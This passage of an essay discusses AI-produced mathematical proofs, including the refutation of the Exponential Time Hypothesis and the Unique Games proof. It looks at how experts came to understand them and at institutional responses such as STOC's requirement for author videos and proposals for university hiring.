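where O stands for constants that don't depend on *n* or *m*. The important part is what multiplies *n* in the exponent, log log *n* / √(log *n*). With logarithms to base 2, this is 4/4 = 1 for 2¹⁶ variables, 6/8 = 0.75 for 2⁶⁴ and 8/16 = 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶. It keeps falling towards zero, so whichever *c* somebody proposes, the algorithm eventually takes less time than 2ᶜⁿ. The fall is so slow that the algorithm is unlikely to help anyone solve real problems. It also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that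 problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper does. Both refute the hypothesis, but someone who wants the stronger bound has to rely on the paper.

Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, writing 14 million tokens in the process. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the result also has a Lean proof. The site that hosts the paper labels it "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". Anthropic therefore published a complete proof that, according to the second label, people only partly understand.

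By 28 October two people outside these companies, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted their own proofs. Both aimed for simplicity rather than the best bounds, much as the shortest proofs about small networks gave up some accuracy. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's paper as the starting point for anyone who wanted to understand the result. Another researcher, Bernardo Subercaseaux, had already noticed a further consequence for a much wider class of computations. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and the theorist Ryan Williams to study the proof. Less than four weeks after the release, Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, posted a rough outline for general readers, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

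This is probably close to the best outcome for a proof that arrives without much explanation. Experts could turn it into something teachable in two days because they knew the problem well, had good reason to believe the proof worked, and had a readable statement and a paper as well as the Lean code. But O'Donnell and Kintali supplied the simpler explanations, so a developer could not fairly claim credit for them.

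Understanding took longer with the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems even slightly better approximate solutions than the standard ones are very hard to find. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October, along with results on hundreds of other problems. The next day Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that a Lean certificate existed but that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. She asked the model GPT-6 Astra what one of the paper's main components was supposed to do, and it put the answer together from claims all over the paper.

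Moshkovitz then studied the proof with Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. About three weeks after the release, she gave two whiteboard talks on the proof, and Aaronson thought she probably understood it by then as well as anyone did. The proof had been unreadable in early October, but an expert could teach it by the end of the month. An AI reader helped, as better tools can help with any deposited file, but understanding this one paper still took several leading specialists weeks of work.

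Few results will get this much attention. OpenAI's repository listed 719 manuscripts by 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics, promised mathematicians $15 million in money and resources to evaluate AI-produced work. Spread evenly over those manuscripts, the $15 million would come to about $21,000 each.

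### Why a true result might be enough

People who think a checked result is enough can point out that mathematicians constantly use theorems whose proofs they have never read. Fortnow hadn't verified the refutation, but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". Theorists now have reason to stop deriving consequences from the hypothesis, and those who had relied on it know which of their results need new support.

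A result can also make it easier to find an explanation of why it is true. Before October, someone looking for a simple refutation had to consider that the hypothesis might be true, but afterwards they knew that a refutation existed and roughly how strong it could be. If developers had to hold back every proof until people understood it, O'Donnell and Kintali would have had no proof to simplify.

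The dispute over the four-colour theorem shows which complaints this defence can answer and which it can't. The theorem says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and checking them by computer. Many mathematicians were unhappy because no person could check the whole proof by hand. Georges Gonthier answered that complaint in 2005 by completing a proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. But some had also complained that the proof gave no real insight into why four colours suffice, and checking it in Coq couldn't provide that insight. A simplified proof from 1997 still relied on a computer to work through 633 arrangements.

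### Why mathematicians want to understand

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that the quarrel arose because people wanted to understand the proof, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He thought mathematicians succeed when they help people think about mathematics more clearly, and that producing theorems is one way of doing this rather than the aim itself.

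Thurston's evidence came from his own experience. In the 1970s he proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, somewhat like the pages of a book. Within a few years most people had left the subject, and people were telling students to avoid it because Thurston was finishing it off. He thought plenty of good questions remained, but his papers assumed a background that newcomers didn't have and did little to pass on the thinking behind the proofs. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his ideas. He proved fewer theorems as a result, but many other people could contribute.

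Unexplained AI proofs could drive people away from a subject, which is a stronger objection to them than that they are ugly. Thurston's theorems about foliations could all be true and available to everyone, and the subject could still lose the people who would have developed it. An AI developer who releases hundreds of proofs at once could cause the same loss in many subjects.

The physicist Mario Krenn has made a related argument about physics. Krenn wrote a program called Melvin that searched for arrangements of lasers, crystals and other optical parts that would produce particular quantum states. His group could check each design, but one solution looked strange to them. Once they worked out that it depended on making the paths of photons from different crystals overlap, they could use the same principle in other experiments without the program.

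In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Krenn and colleagues borrow a criterion from the philosophy of science, that scientists understand a theory if they can recognise its typical consequences without doing exact calculations. By this standard, an AI has passed on understanding only if a person who has learned from it can recognise such consequences. This is close to what researchers asked of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves.

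Thurston and Krenn are persuasive about what researchers need to continue a subject, but neither gives a good reason to withhold a checked result until somebody can explain it. The events of October suggest that publishing early can speed up the explanation. A Lean proof with a clear statement may satisfy a rule meant to let others use what an AI system has established. If the rule is also meant to let people carry on the work, the developer has to provide, or at least pay for, something like O'Donnell's paper as well.

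### Raw data and its critics

OpenAI's own account has moved in this direction. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, released by OpenAI on 6 October, promised better writing in future papers and money for workshops on understanding major AI results. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", organising groups to understand the results and advising on how to release them.

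Describing the papers as raw data is honest, and it concedes the main point, because raw data is what a researcher has before explaining anything. It could also become an excuse for a company to leave the explaining to people who didn't choose the problems or the timing. In TechRadar's *Sam Altman defends OpenAI's science blitz*, academics compare the large number of new papers to a "giant bomb", but OpenAI's chief executive refuses to slow their release. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported in November that the company's lack of transparency was still causing problems.

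Some critics care more about the system that produced the proofs than about the proofs themselves. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI hadn't described its procedure. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go or went back and forth with Lean, or whether the method would work outside mathematics. OpenAI did publish some details. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372 of them, 42% of which had a complete Lean certificate. But only ten results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

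This secrecy limits what people can learn from the theorems, but it doesn't weaken them, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how anyone found it. A mathematician would like to know which approaches the model tried and dropped, and why it stopped working on some problems, but a finished proof contains almost none of this.

Even a well-explained proof can leave readers with the wrong idea of what an AI contributed. When OpenAI announced a result on soficity, a question about the structure of groups, its press release seemed to leave out two recent papers that had prepared the way. Francesco Fournier-Facio, quoted in Scientific American, said that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit those ideas in the paper, but that less care had gone into the publicity.

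### Asking authors to explain themselves

Conferences and universities face a more ordinary version of this problem. *Explaining the New Policies* describes how STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding them or why they matter. The organisers worried that speakers wouldn't be able to answer basic questions about their own papers.

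Each submission therefore needs a video of an author explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them has to give the talk and appear on screen. The videos won't be published, and reviewers don't have to watch them. However, reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, so STOC can turn away a correct and important theorem if its authors can't explain it.

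STOC also limits each author to five submissions, names the authors and makes the papers public. It received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years and lists 1,665 for 2027. Watching a 25-minute video for each paper to check whether somebody understands it would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 programme committee members, which is a modest amount of work.

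In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), Fortnow worries that this check will put non-native English speakers at a disadvantage. Fortnow also expects some authors to let AI write their scripts, although viewers could probably tell. Nobody can interrupt a recorded talk to ask a question, and an author who has memorized half an hour of explanation might be unable to answer one.

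A proposal for university hiring deals with this better. A group of theory faculty, quoted in *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026), suggests that departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. The group also suggests testing more thoroughly whether candidates understand these works, for instance in a "chalk talk", where the candidate explains the mathematics at a blackboard and takes questions. Fortnow adds that an AI interviewer could do some of this testing, but expects that departments would feel uneasy about it.

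A regulator could apply this test to AI developers by asking a company to send somebody who can explain a result and answer questions the company hasn't seen. A company that had only a Lean file would fail, even if the proof were correct. Passing would show only that one person understands the result, and the company would still have to teach it to everybody else.

### Knowledge without a checker

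Most of a model's knowledge can't be delivered as a machine-checkable proof. If a hospital's model predicts that a patient will bleed, no proof checker can confirm that from axioms. The doctors can wait and see, but one patient's outcome can't establish whether the prediction was well founded. Over thousands of patients, they can measure how often the model is right and still not know when it will fail.

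Software is closer to mathematics. A developer can sometimes prove that a program meets a precise specification, and the user can then rely on the program without reading it. Researchers have also proved properties of neural networks, but only very small ones. In both cases, somebody still has to write a specification that captures what people care about. A developer might prove that a program never recommends more than a certain dose of a drug, but doctors would still need to know whether that dose is safe.
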